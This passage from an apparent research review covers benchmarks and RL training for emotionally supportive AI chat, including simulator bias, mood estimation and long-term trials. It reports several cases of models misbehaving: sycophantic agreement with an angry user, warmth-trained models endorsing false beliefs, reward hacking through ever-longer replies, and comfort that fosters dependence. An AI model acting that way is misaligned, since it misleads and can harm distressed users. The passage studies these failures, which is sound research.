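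Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ranked in the top three when the same model ran the simulator, but human voters ranked them eighth and ninth.

Replacing Qwen3-Max with DeepSeek as the simulated user lowered Qwen3-Max's score by 5.8 points and raised DeepSeek's by 8.9. Of the other 13 models, 12 changed by 2.5 points or less. MiniMax M2.5 gained 9.2 points, although DeepSeek didn't make it. People ranked MiniMax twelfth, much closer to its rank with the Qwen user than with the DeepSeek one. DeepSeek may therefore favour a style that it shares with MiniMax, which would make self-preference one case of a broader bias.

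Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a close relative of Qwen3-Max, had no such advantage. It scored two points lower when Qwen3-Max simulated the user than when DeepSeek did. Excluding every model from the simulator's company would therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the bias. Using several simulators and comparing them with people is safer.

Other benchmarks could also favour a model that they use as the simulated user or judge. GPT-4o plays the user in ETrajEval, where a version of GPT-4o came second in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges EMPA and came fourth there. These results don't prove favouritism, but neither ranking includes human votes that could rule it out.

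### People who label their own feelings

In *AttuneBench*, from May 2026, eleven American adults spoke as themselves rather than playing a role. They held 200 conversations with eight models, without knowing which model they were talking to. The program assigned topics from a list of 50, such as money, politics and friends, so participants weren't always talking about something that troubled them.

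Participants rated their mood on 20 emotion words before and after each conversation and marked the turns where their feelings shifted. For every reply, they answered yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and what they would have preferred. They also ranked three versions of the reply: the original, a second attempt that took their preferences into account, and one they wrote themselves.

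Eleven models then went through the recorded conversations one turn at a time. At each turn, each model drafted its own reply before seeing the original, then predicted the participant's feelings and preferences.

The models' rankings on these skills were largely independent. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, at 65%, but worst at predicting yes-or-no preferences, at 77%. Mistral Large was best on the yes-or-no questions, at 83%, but worst at naming emotions when near misses earned partial credit. Across the models, performance on the two kinds of preference prediction had a correlation of −0.36. Five models' rankings of the three versions of a reply tended to go against the participants' rankings.

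If these skills are separate, a single empathy score could hide that a model lacks one of them. But the evidence is uneven. Exact naming of emotions did not reliably distinguish the models, and a measure that is mostly noise will look independent of everything else. The scores for the models' own drafts came from a judge model, Mistral Large, not from the participants, and the researchers treat them as supplementary. They are therefore weak evidence about how well a model writes for real people.

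The models were worst at naming feelings in the 40 conversations that left the participant in a worse mood, averaging 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 in conversations that improved the participant's mood. They also did worse with participants who had a mental health diagnosis (0.20, against 0.31 for the others). Only five participants had a diagnosis, so that gap could reflect those particular people.

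AttuneBench cannot measure steering, because each participant in the recorded conversations was replying to a different model from the one being tested. If the tested model drafts a question that would have changed the conversation, the recording continues unchanged.

The recordings could still help validate the steering scores, because they are public and include each participant's mood before and after. Researchers could run EMPA's judge or ETrajEval's mood reader on the 200 conversations and check whether higher scores go with larger improvements in mood. EMPA's judge would need a persona card for each participant, but AttuneBench's psychological profiles could supply part of it.

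### Can a model tell that someone feels better?

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial answer, because it had a language model estimate real users' feelings at the start and end of a conversation. The system is a companion that infers how a user feels about an event, chooses a strategy such as reinterpretation or distraction, and talks the user through it. Nineteen adults used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions, half of them shorter than three minutes.

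Before and after each session, participants rated how pleasant, how activated or calm, and how in control they felt, each on a scale from 1 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the text. For pleasantness, its estimates correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.68 before the conversation and 0.61 afterwards. For activation, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.18. Claude also had notes on each person's past sessions, which a benchmark's mood reader does not normally have.

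A score for steering has to detect change, and Claude's estimates of change were much worse. Quan and colleagues publish the average change in participants' ratings and Claude's average error before and after, which together give the average change in Claude's estimates.

| Rating, from 1 to 9 | Change participants reported | Change in Claude's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | +0.53 | +0.18 |
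| Activation | +0.33 | −0.63 |
| Feeling in control | +0.47 | +0.14 |

Claude's estimates captured only about a third of the average improvement in pleasantness. Claude also estimated that the conversations had calmed people down, but on average people were more activated afterward. ETrajEval may make similar errors because it infers a user's progress from the text alone. An estimator can apparently be fairly good at distinguishing happy people from unhappy ones and still misjudge how a conversation affected them, though one study with one estimator cannot show how large the error would be elsewhere.

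Participants' ratings of how well PAIR had understood them were also almost unrelated to the numerical error in its estimates. They felt understood when the companion asked about the situation and acknowledged the feeling before giving advice. Their ratings of PAIR's understanding had a small positive correlation (0.13) with improvement in mood.

The improvement is hard to credit to PAIR because the study had no comparison group. Pleasantness rose by an average of 1.34 points in sessions that began with unpleasant feelings and fell by 0.11 in those that began with pleasant ones. PAIR may have helped the people who needed it, but unusually bad moods tend to lift anyway. One participant said that simply writing a problem down made it feel smaller, and Quan and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group that keeps a journal without guidance.

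On some evenings, PAIR also asked participants whether they had followed earlier suggestions. In 24 of 44 answers, they said they had tried one and it had helped. This gives a little evidence about what happened after the conversation ended, but it doesn't show how long any improvement in mood lasted.

Familiarity with a chatbot can change a user's ratings even if the model gets no better at helping. In *Tailored to you*, a randomised trial by Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used information about the person and others did not. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use and much less from personalisation. Participants' ratings of PAIR's helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, but this may not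 mean that the model learned to support them better.

The trial measured closeness, disclosure and reliance on advice, so it can't show whether anyone's relationships improved. But in its two-day pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes steered badly by making a conversation more emotional than it needed to be. The researchers rewrote the model's instructions to stop this.

### Better now or better later?

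Grief and loneliness last longer than a chat, so asking people how they feel at the end of one can miss later effects. Studies over longer periods have produced mixed results. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) analysed the language of Reddit users for a year before and a year after they first mentioned using a companion chatbot. It found both benefits, such as emotional validation and social confidence, and risks, such as withdrawal from other people. However, the chatbot may not have caused these changes, because people choose when to start using one. If someone downloads a companion after a divorce, the following year will differ from the previous one with or without the chatbot.

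A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to different conversations at random. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Some talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. The researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term benefit compared with casual conversation.

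The trial suggests that whether a user acts may be a poor measure of success. Most people in it acted, but on average they were no better off for it. On the proactive axis, EMPA gives its largest rewards for renewing someone's motivation or removing a barrier to action.

Another randomised trial had a better outcome. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app, and people who used it reported more positive feelings, a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness. The two trials don't contradict each other, because an app built for this purpose may do things that a general chatbot does not. The paper does not establish whether the benefits last.

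*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the month-long trial that most clearly separates the two moments. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They made these versions by adding or subtracting a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either emotional or political topics.

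Participants rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. They also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection at the start and end of the month.

The warm versions put people in a better mood than the cold ones did, by 2.5 percentage points of the scale, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. After a month, the difference in emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval ±0.05 standard deviations), and the difference in social health was too small to distinguish from chance. A benchmark based only on mood at the end of each conversation would have scored the warm versions higher, even though the questionnaires a month later showed no clear benefit.

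The same happened with how engaging people found the model. The warm versions led by 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation but by only 4 in the twentieth. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

People who talked about emotional topics finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to a model only once, a month earlier. The emotional group was no worse off than these people, while the political group was better off. The emotional conversations may therefore have taken time from something more useful instead of doing harm. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation study.

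The table compares the four studies that recorded how users felt around a conversation.

| Study | Measured around the conversation | Measured later | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttuneBench | Mood before and after | Nothing | No control group |
| PAIR | Mood before and after | Whether some suggestions had helped | No control group |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Well-being after | Well-being two weeks later | Casual conversation |
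| Kirk and colleagues | Mood before and after | Emotional and social health after a month | Colder models and political topics |

Only the last two studies can separate feeling better at the end of a conversation from being better later, and neither found a lasting benefit from the kind of conversation it tested. However, neither tested a model known to be good at steering. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, which is closer to empathetic language than to empathetic control, and their participants came from the general public, so many had little distress to relieve. A model that reliably found out what Xiaoyue needed might still help her in ways a friendlier Llama would not.

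Researchers could also test SAGE and EMPA by using them to score the five Llama versions, whose effects on real people are already known. If a benchmark's score rose with warmth, it would reflect the improvement in mood that faded, since warmth made no difference to emotional health a month later.

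## Training models on whole-conversation scores

A conversation's score can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Doing this with emotional conversations shows what feedback a model needs to learn to steer them, and whether the skill carries over to users it has not practised on.

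### Which of eight replies helped?

Suppose Xiaoyue talks to a model for eight turns and her mood rises from 40 to 70. The model may have asked one excellent question and been unhelpful otherwise. If the final score is the only feedback, training rewards all eight replies equally. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which turns caused a result.

Zhu and colleagues developed a method for this called CTC-GRPO and used EIBench's simulated users for practice. It extends GRPO, a common way of training language models that compares several attempts at the same task. The model has eight conversations with the same simulated user, and each receives an outcome reward, which is EIBench's final score on a scale from −1 to +1. The method then calculates how far each conversation was above or below the group's average:

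conversation credit = (outcome − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four conversations with the customer who wants a late refund score 0.2 and four score −0.2, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so each better conversation gets a credit of +1 and each worse one gets −1. Ordinary GRPO would stop here and give +1 to every reply in a better conversation.

CTC-GRPO adds a process reward for each turn. EIBench's simulator already updates the customer's negative emotion and the relationship after every reply, so no additional judge is necessary:

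process reward = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship / 100)

Suppose one of the better conversations has three replies. The first improves both numbers by 10 points, the most the simulator allows for one reply. The second worsens both by 5, and the third improves both by 1. The process rewards are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.01, and their average is 0.02. The method subtracts this average from each reward, multiplies each difference by 15, and adds the product to the conversation's credit of +1.

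| Reply | Process reward | After subtracting the average | Multiplied by 15 | Final credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Second | −0.05 | −0.07 | −1.05 | −0.05 |
| Third | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.85 |

The model now learns most from the first reply and almost nothing from the second, although both belong to a successful conversation. The process rewards are multiplied by 15 because they are only hundredths, while the conversation credits are around 1. Zhu and colleagues tried factors from 0 to 20 and got the best results between 10 and 15.

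Subtracting the average keeps the method from counting the same success twice. Without this step, all three replies would get an extra 0.30 because the conversation went well, which the outcome reward already reflects. After the subtraction, the adjustments sum to zero, so they only move credit between replies.

### What the turn rewards add

Training took 250 updates and about 29 hours on eight A100 processors. The table shows Qwen3-8B's EIBench scores before training, after training with the full method, and after training with versions of the method each missing one part.

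| Version | Support | Charm | Repair | Defence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −43.3 | 14.6 | −35.9 | −21.4 | −22.4 |
| No process reward | −6.2 | 22.6 | −14.1 | −16.0 | −4.9 |
| Average not subtracted | 23.6 | 14.2 | 7.8 | −2.0 | 10.0 |
| No minimum for the standard deviation | 30.2 | 37.2 | 10.1 | −11.1 | 14.4 |
| Full CTC-GRPO | 43.5 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 0.2 | 22.4 |

The full method moved the model from last place to a score between those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When trained with only the final outcome as feedback, the model stopped improving after about 80 updates and would have ranked second from last. The fourth row sets a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation. Without it, when all eight conversations end almost identically, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn chance differences into large credits.

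Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already produces now and then. An eight-billion-parameter model therefore already had most of the ability it needed to do well on EIBench, and its low score before training came partly from bad habits. Some of these habits were specific to the test. Before training, the model's replies grew from 78 characters at the first turn to 161 at the eighth, as users became harder to please. After training, they peaked at 130 characters at the third turn and then shortened. Zhu and colleagues note that the reward has no explicit target for length, but it discouraged long replies indirectly because the simulator's instructions penalise them.

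In defence scenes, the average user still ended about where he started, and the reward did not depend on whether the model had kept its limit.

The training had little effect on other abilities. Scores for science questions, programming and following instructions changed by no more than two points, while the score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 67.9. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the mathematics score fell from 73.3 to 69.6.

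### Credit for effects that arrive later

CTC-GRPO's process reward measures only the change immediately after a reply. If asking Xiaoyue why she quit upsets her at first but helps her open up two turns later, the question loses credit and the later reply gains it. The outcome reward only partly corrects this, because it gives both the same credit.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give early replies credit for later progress. It has the same developers and code repository as MAPO and appears to be a later version of it. It uses EMPA's simulated users, and the reward for each turn is how much closer the user moves to having no unmet needs. MICA also calculates a return for each reply, which adds the rewards of all later turns, discounted by 5% per turn of delay.

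Suppose three replies change the distance by −1, 1 and 4 points, where a positive number is an improvement. The return for the last reply is 4. For the second it is 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8, and for the first it is −1 + 0.95 × 4.8, or about 3.6. The first reply made things worse on its own turn but has a high return because of the improvements that followed. MICA compares each return with the returns at the same turn in other conversations with the same user. It then averages the result with a similar comparison of the immediate rewards.

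The table compares MICA with ordinary GRPO, which received the same turn rewards summed into one number per conversation. EmoBench consists of multiple-choice questions about emotional situations. In EQ-Bench, a judge model rates role-play and analysis.

| Model | EMPA before | EMPA after GRPO | EMPA after MICA | EmoBench, before and after MICA | EQ-Bench, before and after MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
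| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 | 51.5, 54.2 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 | 49.0, 53.0 | 71.2, 74.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 | 53.0, 55.3 | 68.2, 72.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 | 56.5, 58.2 | 74.0, 75.7 |

Both methods used the same rewards, so the gap between them comes from how they distributed credit. Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.5 points on EMPA but only 2.7 on EmoBench and 1.3 on EQ-Bench. A model can evidently get much better at EMPA's conversations without getting much better at answering questions about emotions.

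Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight on long-range returns from 0 to 1 and ran five trials at each setting. Qwen2.5-7B passed an average of 8.0 of EMPA's 30 scenarios with no weight on returns, 9.0 with equal weights, and 8.4 with returns alone. These averages are too close to show that returns made success more likely. However, results varied much less between trials with equal weights, with a standard deviation of 0.71 passes compared with 2.55 without returns. Conversations grew from about 27 turns without returns to 32 with returns alone. EmoBench and EQ-Bench scores barely changed at any setting.

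Learning more from later effects changed how the model conducted a conversation but barely changed its answers to separate questions. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of test measure different skills. It separates control from emotional understanding but not from warm language, which neither of the other tests measures. The separation is also incomplete, because CTC-GRPO training raised Qwen3-32B's score on a newer version of EQ-Bench from 74.3 to 84.5, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

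MICA still compares conversations that have diverged. By turn five, Xiaoyue may be talking about journalism in one conversation and defending her timetable in another, so a better return may only reflect an easier position. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, instead try different strategies from the same point in a conversation. Their program builds a tree of possible conversations, with a choice of eight strategies at each turn, and looks up to three turns ahead.

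The training objective then treats the value of good endings as a flow through the tree. In the idealised version, the model should choose each strategy in proportion to the total reward of the endings it can lead to. If asking a question leads to endings worth 3 points in total and offering comfort leads to endings worth 1, the model should ask the question 75% of the time. A question that earns little immediately can therefore get credit for the good endings it leads to, and the model still uses a variety of strategies.

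However, the rewards passed back through this tree are mostly ratings of language. A judge model scores each reply for empathy, useful information, naturalness and choice of strategy, and is instructed to rate only the latest reply. The user's reaction counts mainly if she gives up on the conversation, which reduces the value of that branch to zero. The method traces later effects well, but it would need a reward based on the user's state to directly train a model to steer the conversation.

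Human experts preferred the trained model's support to GPT-4o's in 48.5% of comparisons, preferred GPT-4o's in 16.3%, and rated the rest as ties. This is a strong result because Zou and colleagues started from a model with only seven billion parameters. Some of the advantage may come from planning, since their system also simulates the user's possible answers before it replies. The experts' preference also doesn't measure whether either model left anyone feeling better.

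### Choosing which users to practise with

RLVER, a 2025 method from SAGE's developers, trains a model on the simulated user's final emotion, without assigning credit to individual turns. The model practices equally with every type of user. This wastes many conversations, because comparing the model's attempts with one user teaches it very little when they all succeed or all fail.

The method in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, from August 2026, keeps RLVER's reward but changes the practice. It describes users by how readily they disclose things, how intense their emotions are and how much they trust the model, which gives 24 combinations. For each combination and type of need, the program tracks the share of conversations, p, that end above a set emotion level. It then calculates a priority:

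priority = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

While one loop improves the model's replies, another changes which types of user it talks to. A type's priority is 1 when the model succeeds with it half the time, 0.2 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The program adds a bonus for types it has rarely tried and picks some at random, so no type disappears from practice.

The simulator stays fixed while the model trains. If the simulator were trained too, the simulated users could become easier to please or forget what they needed, and a rising score would no longer mean that the model had improved.

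RLVER raised Qwen3-8B's SAGE score from 53.9 to 72.0, and the dual-loop method raised it to 79.2 with the same number of practice conversations. The worst of three dual-loop runs (78.1) beat the best RLVER run (73.8). A final score alone can therefore teach a model a lot if the practice conversations are informative.

The dual-loop paper also includes a case in which a model makes the user feel worse by echoing her anger. A 23-year-old illustrator is furious that her partner belittles her work. Her hidden need is to be recognised as an artist and to think through what she expects from the relationship. Her emotion score starts at 40, and the untrained model's general relationship advice raises it only to 45. The RLVER model matches her hostility and sides with her, with lines such as "You are right. He ignored you by choice," and her score falls to 10. The dual-loop model talks about the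 work she put into her art and asks what her own standards mean to her, and her score rises to 98.

The case is a selected example, but it bears on the worry that models could raise SAGE's score by telling users what they want to hear. This user did not reward agreement, yet the RLVER model, which had trained on the same kind of score, agreed with her anyway, perhaps because agreement had raised its score with other users.

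### Learning to help or to please a simulator?

A model trained with one simulator may learn what works with that simulator in particular. The simplest check is to test it with a different one. With DeepSeek V4 Pro playing the user, the Qwen3-8B model trained by Zhu and colleagues scored 16.6 on EIBench, compared with −23.7 before training, and kept about 90% of the gain it had shown with the training simulator. The trained Qwen3-32B kept only about half of its gain, which fell from 25.3 points with the training simulator to 13.1 with the new one.

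With the Qwen3-Max user from training, the trained 32B model would have ranked first on the leaderboard and the trained 8B model second, but with the DeepSeek user they would have ranked about eighth and tenth. The 8B model's scores fell most in support and charm scenes, by 9.1 and 8.2 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that two simulators can easily differ on how comforting a reply is, while an apology or a firm refusal is easier to recognise.

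The test with DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the model playing the user but kept the same user profiles and anchors. SAGE differs more because it has its own characters and scoring. On SAGE, the trained models' averages rose from 16.3 to 28.7 and from 27.5 to 39.6. Some of what they learned transfers, but both averages remain below 40, the level under which SAGE's users respond negatively. These figures are comparable only with each other, because the dual-loop paper reports a much higher SAGE score for Qwen3-8B before any training.

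Their own results show the clearest sign of overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training material. One version trained with all 24 types of user but did not adjust the choice of user type to the model's progress.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | SAGE | EIBench average | EIBench support scenes | Human rating, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | −22.4 | −43.3 | 2.3 |
| RLVER | 72.0 | −9.8 | −34.3 | 3.0 |
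| 24 user types, no adaptation | 69.4 | −40.6 | −75.2 | 2.7 |
| Dual-loop | 79.2 | −7.6 | −27.6 | 3.5 |

The version without adaptation gained 15.5 points on SAGE and lost 18.2 on EIBench. Its score fell most in charm and support scenes, and support is the skill that SAGE is meant to measure. DeepSeek-V3, SAGE's usual simulated user, also played the user in training, while Qwen3-Max played the user in EIBench. This version may therefore have learned a kind of comfort that works on DeepSeek-V3 but puts off Qwen3-Max. The full dual-loop method improved on both benchmarks, but the simulated users it talked to in EIBench's support scenes still ended worse off than they started.

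The human ratings support the SAGE results. Three annotators, who did not know which model they were rating, scored conversations from 100 scenarios and agreed well with each other. They preferred every trained version to the original, including the one that did badly on EIBench. But the conversations were with simulated users, and a simulated user who cheers up easily can make a mediocre reply look effective.

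A sample conversation from MICA shows how this could happen. The simulated user is overjoyed because she has finally learned to parallel park. Over twelve turns she tells the model about a harsh driving instructor, a failed test and a humiliating time in a school choir, and she works out for herself what these experiences have in common. The model mostly congratulates her and never asks her a real question. It describes one feeling as "more moving than any external success" and, two turns later, another as "more precious than any external success".

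EMPA's judge gave eleven of the twelve replies a point on every axis, although its rubric penalises repeated stock phrases. A user who reaches each new insight without help will make steady progress with any pleasant listener. This conversation is also a poor test of steering because the user was happy at the start.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with three different judges to check whether MICA depends on a particular one. EMPA scores for the same model differed by at most 2.7 points across the three, so the training did not depend on a single judge's quirks. The practice simulator was also a different model from the one in the final test. However, all the final tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and a stricter judge such as GPT-5.5 might give much lower scores.

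Echo-N1's developers trained it on rewards for single replies. A reply earned one point if a judge model preferred it to a reference reply and another if a second judge rated it as human-sounding. The model then passed 14 of 30 whole-conversation scenarios, while Qwen3-32B, on which it was based, passed none. Training on single replies can evidently improve a conversation score, which complicates the distinction between language and control. One reason may be that the judge had to infer the user's needs from the earlier conversation. Another may be that EMPA, the same team's method, also awards points reply by reply.

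The size of Echo-N1's improvement is uncertain because the untrained Qwen3-32B did better in the MICA experiments, with 19 passes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the reference replies that Echo-N1 was trained to beat and judged the test, so Echo-N1 may have learned Gemini's preferences as well as some skill.

The most useful finding from Echo-N1 may be what went wrong when Zhang and colleagues tried using WorldPM, a model that gives each reply a numerical score, to provide rewards. On held-out examples, WorldPM identified the better reply 98.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the judge they eventually used. But it favoured long replies, and the model being trained soon produced longer and longer ones until it reached the limit. A score can be accurate on ordinary replies but stop working once a model is trained to maximise it. Simulated users that rank existing models fairly well could fail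 in the same way.

None of these projects measured whether people with troubles of their own felt better after talking to the trained model. Extending EIBench's human comparisons to the trained models would be an inexpensive place to start, since those comparisons covered only the 15 models on the leaderboard. The trained Qwen3-8B would come about second if people react like the user simulated by Qwen3-Max, and about tenth if they react like the one simulated by DeepSeek.

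## What the conversation should be steered towards

So far, benchmark designers have decided where a supportive conversation should go. The target is a better mood in SAGE and ETrajEval, needs being met in EMPA, and a realistic outcome for the scene in EIBench. The choice matters more once developers train on the score, because training makes a model better at reaching the target whether or not the target is good for the user.

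### When a better mood is the wrong result

Suppose Xiaoyue wrongly believes that the journalism school ignores the exam scores of applicants who have worked in the media. If the model agrees with her, she will stop worrying and her mood will improve, but she may also stop revising for the exam.

Models that sound warmer do agree with false beliefs more often, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found. They rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the results. The models then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more errors on all four tests, from 4.9 percentage points more on trivia to 8.6 more on medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points,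 which is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

The gap between the warm and original versions was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 when the user also expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users included a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models label it a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

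Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so retraining alone does not explain the result. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Chi and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between soothing people and endorsing their accounts, perhaps because the two studies dealt with different kinds of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much a text resembled the words that follow "The friend said" rather than "The stranger said", and in the study by Chi and colleagues, the friend endorsed people's accounts more than the therapist did. Training a model to sound like a good therapist might therefore harm its accuracy less, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test that.

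Their questions were also single messages, whereas a user in a long conversation can keep insisting. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeated the same false statement to seven models. The most resistant model endorsed the statement in only 0.08% of its replies, and the least resistant did so in 12.3%. The lowest figure shows that a model can resist this kind of pressure almost completely.

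Distraction can also improve someone's mood without helping much, and it improved mood fastest in the tests by Tan and colleagues. If Xiaoyue has until Friday to register for her exam and is avoiding the form, an evening of talk about films would raise her mood score, but she might miss the deadline and lose the year. If she has already sat the exam and is waiting for the result, the same conversation might be exactly what she needs, but the two cases can't be told apart by a mood score.

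Sometimes a bad mood is also the right response to what has happened. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it matches its object, as grief matches a death. Amia Srinivasan has argued that anger at an injustice can be apt even when it doesn't help the angry person. ETrajEval's office worker has good reason to be angry with the colleague who is undermining him, and he may need some of that anger to complain to his manager. A model that talked him out of his anger would still raise his mood scores.

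EIBench can handle this better, because its designers can place the success anchor for a bereaved user at a point where she is still sad. Cheering her up beyond that point neither raises nor lowers the model's score. EMPA tracks needs instead of mood, so a user could in principle have all her needs met and still be grieving.

### Sympathy that excuses too much

A model can also comfort someone by accepting a bad excuse. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated users in 298 scenarios, which ranged from serious crimes and moral dilemmas to harmless topics. Each user talked to five models, once with a steady personality and once with instructions to escalate. The escalating users began with mild confusion, then blamed other people, challenged the model directly, and finally withdrew from the argument.

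In one example, a user says, "One vase doesn't matter, stores are rich." The model accepts this excuse by agreeing that it may not matter much, and then asks the user to act responsibly. In another, a user who had taken pills asks whether what happened was his fault. The model answers that illegal behaviour can never be justified and ignores what he disclosed about losing control. Deng and colleagues argue that a model should acknowledge the feeling and keep the moral point in the same reply. To the second user, it might say, "It sounds frightening not to have been in control. Someone else still got hurt by it, so what could you do for them now?"

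Escalation raised the share of GPT-4o's conversations with at least one breakdown from 64.4% to 76.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 78.9% to 90.9%. The other three models were above 90% with or without escalation. All five models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The definition of a breakdown seems broad, because 84% of the conversations on harmless topics contained one even without escalation.

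With GPT-4o as the judge, a version of Llama 3 8B tuned for emotional support scored higher than the original model for empathy (6.8 out of 10, against 6.5) but lower for ethical guidance (6.4 against 6.6). With Gemini 2.5 as the judge, the gain in empathy almost disappeared, and the loss in ethical guidance grew to half a point. The tuning may therefore have weakened the model's moral guidance without making it noticeably more empathetic.

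The judges are least reliable on ethical guidance, the quality that matters most here. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average ratings of three human annotators at 0.65 for empathy but only 0.34 for ethical guidance. To stop a model from excusing everything, as EIBench's defence scenes would require, a developer could add ethical guidance to a conversation score. But a model trained on that score might learn the judge's mistakes about ethics.

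### The case for relief, and for something more

Researchers have proposed at least four kinds of target for these conversations. The table shows what would count as success with Xiaoyue under each.

| Target | Evidence of success | When a tester can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | She feels better than when she started | At the end of the conversation |
| Her own abilities | She copes with the next bad score, makes her own decisions and stays close to friends | Weeks or months later |
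| Clinical standards | The replies meet criteria that clinicians wrote for such conversations | As soon as the model replies |
| Flourishing | The model behaves in ways that experts associate with a better life | During the conversation, by inference |

Relief is a reasonable target because most people in distress want it, a tester can check it immediately, and nobody has to decide how the user ought to live. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) want a broader target, but they accept that comfort suits acute or uncontrollable stress and that testers can judge a one-off conversation by itself. They are concerned about people who return to the same system for weeks or months.

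Suppose Xiaoyue asks every night whether she was right to quit, and the model reassures her each time. Each conversation ends well and earns a good score, but a week of good scores might be a sign that she is getting worse. Wang and colleagues cite psychological research showing that repeated reassurance can prolong depressive rumination, in which someone keeps returning to the same worries.

Wang and colleagues audited the titles and abstracts of a random sample of 91 papers on emotional support, empathetic dialogue, mental health chatbots and AI companions. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed at relief, and only one considered risks such as dependence or loss of autonomy. None of the 91 measured whether users kept their own abilities, and none followed users over time. The audit could have missed a follow-up described only in the main text, but a paper designed around long-term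 effects would probably mention them in its abstract.

They also examined 300 supporters' messages from the ESConv conversations. In 43% of them, the supporter did something that might strengthen the other person's abilities. About half of those messages (22% of the total) were ordinary suggestions. Only 4% offered another way to see the situation, and 6.7% built the person's confidence in coping. The 43% figure is generous because it counts every suggestion, and someone who gets a suggestion every time may stop looking for solutions herself. Language models did all the labelling and agreed only moderately on the detailed categories.

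### Whether users keep their own abilities

Wang and colleagues call their alternative capability-sustaining emotional dialogue. They think effective support should preserve or strengthen a user's ability to regulate her emotions, cope actively with problems, make decisions she endorses, and stay connected to other people. A model should still understand the user and meet her immediate needs, but it should also help her practise ways of coping that work without it, leave decisions to her, and encourage contact with other people where that makes sense. With Xiaoyue, it might ask what got her through the last time her scores stalled, or which of her friends would understand the story of the star projector.

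Formally, the user's state after each session has two parts: her passing emotion and her four abilities. The next state depends on the present one, the conversation, and whatever happens to her between sessions. A model can improve her emotion in every session while her abilities decline, which Wang and colleagues call the comfort trap. SAGE and ETrajEval measure only the emotion.

They propose three limits on a model's behaviour, each with its own measure. For dependence, the measure is

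dependence = bad moments taken to the chatbot / all bad moments

If Xiaoyue has ten bad evenings in a month and takes six to the model, handles three alone and calls a friend on one, her dependence is 0.6. For each decision that involves her values, autonomy is the product of three numbers, each either 0 or 1:

autonomy = freely chosen × guided by her goals × critically assessed

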